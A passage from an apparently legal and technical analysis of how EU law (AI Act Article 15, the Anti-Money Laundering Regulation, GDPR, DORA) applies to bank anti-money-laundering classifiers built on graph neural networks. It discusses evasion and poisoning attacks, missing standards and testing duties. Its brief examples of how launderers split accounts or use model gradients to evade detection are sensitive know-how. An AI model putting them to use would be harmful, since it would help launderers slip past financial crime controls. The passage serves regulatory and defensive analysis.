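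The second reading makes more sense of the paragraph as a whole. Evasion attackers often submit their inputs through the normal channel. If everyone with permission to use that channel were an authorised party, the words about inputs designed to cause mistakes would cover little more than tampering with data on its way to the model. Recital 76 also refers to "malicious" third parties, and Nolte and colleagues distinguish the two paragraphs by intention. A customer who arranges payments to avoid an alert is probably an attacker, unlike one who confuses the classifier by accident.

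A test based on intention would be difficult to apply to individual cases. Launderers have split payments and used intermediaries to mislead investigators since long before banks had GNNs. Someone who follows these methods without knowing that a classifier exists does not clearly intend to alter its output, and a bank can't tell from the payments whether the person knew. A provider can avoid this difficulty by testing the same changes under both paragraphs.

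The attacker must also exploit a vulnerability. If a scheme looks exactly like an ordinary payroll, the bank lacks evidence, and it would be odd to call this a weakness of the model. Paragraph 5 fits better when the payments still contain signs of laundering that the model fails to use.

The listed attacks must involve a vulnerability specific to AI. Nolte and colleagues propose testing this by replacing the AI model with one that only follows rules written by people and seeing whether the vulnerability disappears. Suppose a fixed rule flags any account that receives money from six others. A launderer who splits the collecting account in two, with three payers each, evades the rule and may also evade the GNN. Replacing the GNN with the rule would not help, so the vulnerability is not specific to AI. But if the launderer uses the GNN's gradients to find a rewiring that evades detection, replacing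 the GNN would remove the vulnerability. On this test, the general duty of resilience would cover both cases, but the more detailed duty to prevent, detect and respond to attacks would cover only the second.

Paragraph 5 could still apply to an attack in which a bank employee reveals how the model works and a launderer uses that information. The employee is not a third party and may have been authorised to see the information, but the launderer is a third party.

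No court has decided any of this, because the duty does not apply yet. A provider would gain little from arguing that launderers are authorised, because launderers' payments would then be a source of error from the system's interaction with people, which falls under the stricter wording of paragraph 4.

### Missing standards and the evidence that exists

The Act leaves technical detail to harmonised standards. If a provider follows a standard published in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities assume that its system meets the corresponding requirement (a "presumption of conformity").

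These standards are late. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026), the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, appeared in October 2026. The others, including those on robustness and cybersecurity, were still in development.

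A quality management standard can require a provider to have a process for testing, but it can't determine whether losing a fifth of PR-AUC to rewiring is acceptable. Published experiments provide some evidence on most of Article 15's requirements, and no requirement has an agreed measure or pass mark for AML classifiers:

| Requirement | Closest evidence | What a standard would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
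| Declared accuracy | F1 and PR-AUC on AMLWorld and Elliptic | Which measure to declare, and at how many alerts |
| Consistent performance | Maganti's results for each time step; Östman and colleagues' moving test window | How much variation is acceptable, over what period and above what minimum |
| Resilience to errors and faults | Heijmans and colleagues' rewiring of any payment, which resembles corrupted data | Which faults to simulate, and how much of the data they affect |
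| Control of feedback loops | Deprez and colleagues' tests of continual learning, which don't measure the loop itself | Whether periodic retraining counts, and how to measure the bias |
| Resilience to evasion | Attacks by Heijmans and colleagues, Clark, Chen and colleagues, and Frankart and colleagues | What the attacker knows and may change, and the unit of the budget |
| Resilience to data poisoning | Li's guarantee for graph models in general | How many wrong labels a model must withstand |
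| Confidentiality of the model | Chen and colleagues' transfer between detectors, which shows what secrecy is worth | How much an outsider may learn from the model's decisions |

Evasion has the most evidence but may be the hardest to standardise. Heijmans and colleagues use two budgets of 10%, and on Small HI one is more than 500 times the other, so a standard that fixed only the percentage would barely limit the strength of the attack. A standard that fixed the attack in detail would soon be out of date, and providers could train their models to resist only that attack. A standard could instead prescribe how to choose and report the attacks, and let the provider and the supervisor set the pass mark.

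Standards would also have to address whole systems. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring an assessment of each component, followed by a combined result for the system. An AML provider can't work out that result from separate scores, because the GNN and the fixed rules may miss the same schemes. The provider also has to test the two together.

Other sources may help providers before the standards are ready. The Act directs the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 and to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. The Omnibus also confirms a link with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products with digital elements. A product that meets those rules counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers the same requirements. This could save software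 vendors some work. But secure software can still misclassify a valid payment, so a declaration that didn't address evasion wouldn't show whether a classifier can detect rearranged laundering schemes.

### Duties that don't depend on the classification

A bank whose classifier is not high-risk must still follow other EU rules on using it. The most specific is Article 76(5) of the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, which applies to banks from 10 July 2027. Roussos and Hajduk describe it as the first legal provision specifically on banks' use of AI against money laundering.

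The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation allows banks to use automated processes, including AI systems, to make decisions on three conditions. The systems may use only data from the bank's customer checks and monitoring under the Regulation. A person must be meaningfully involved in any decision to accept, refuse or drop a customer, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, or to make checks on a customer stricter or looser. Customers must be able to ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, unless it concerns a report of suspicion to the financial intelligence unit (FIU).

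These conditions protect people whom the classifier flags, because a reviewer can correct a false alarm. The conditions do little about laundering the classifier misses, because nobody reviews it unless the bank also checks a sample of unflagged payments.

The right to an explanation could help a launderer a little. Someone who learns that a bank closed an account because money passed through it too quickly knows what to change next time. The exception for reports limits this, and an explanation of one decision reveals far less than the detailed scores that the attacker sees in most simulated attacks. A bank that models a launderer with limited feedback should still include its explanations in that feedback.

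Data protection law also applies, because training a classifier involves the payments of many innocent customers. The General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal ground for this. Roussos and Hajduk argue that a bank's legal duty to fight laundering is not a sufficient ground, since no law explicitly requires banks to use AI. They consider the bank's legitimate interest a better ground, provided the processing passes a strict test of necessity and fairness to customers. Evidence of robustness could matter in that test, because it is harder to justify processing everyone's payments with a model that launderers can easily evade.

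In exceptional cases and under strict safeguards, the Omnibus now allows providers and deployers of systems that are not high-risk to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct harmful bias. A bank could use this to check whether an attack, or a defence against it, shifts false alarms towards a particular group, but this provision does not require it to. The AI Act does require all providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of the AI systems they work with. At a bank, those staff include the investigators who handle the alerts.

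The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, has applied to banks and most other financial firms since January 2025. All but the smallest firms must test the computer systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. Monitoring payments for laundering is probably one of these functions, because a function counts as critical or important if performing it badly would seriously impair the firm's compliance with financial services law.

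The tests DORA lists include vulnerability scans, source code reviews, scenario-based tests and penetration tests. Firms that supervisors select must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally every three years. In this testing, testers imitate real attackers against live systems.

Such tests can make a white-box attack less likely, because they may reveal how an intruder could steal the model's parameters or training data. They are much less likely to reveal how many schemes the model would miss if launderers rerouted their money, since the bank's systems should accept every payment in such an attack. A bank could plant laundering schemes in its scenario-based tests, but DORA does not specifically require it to. The June 2026 draft of the EU Anti-Money Laundering Authority's guidelines on customer monitoring addresses the subject more directly, as it would have firms stress-test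 the monitoring itself.
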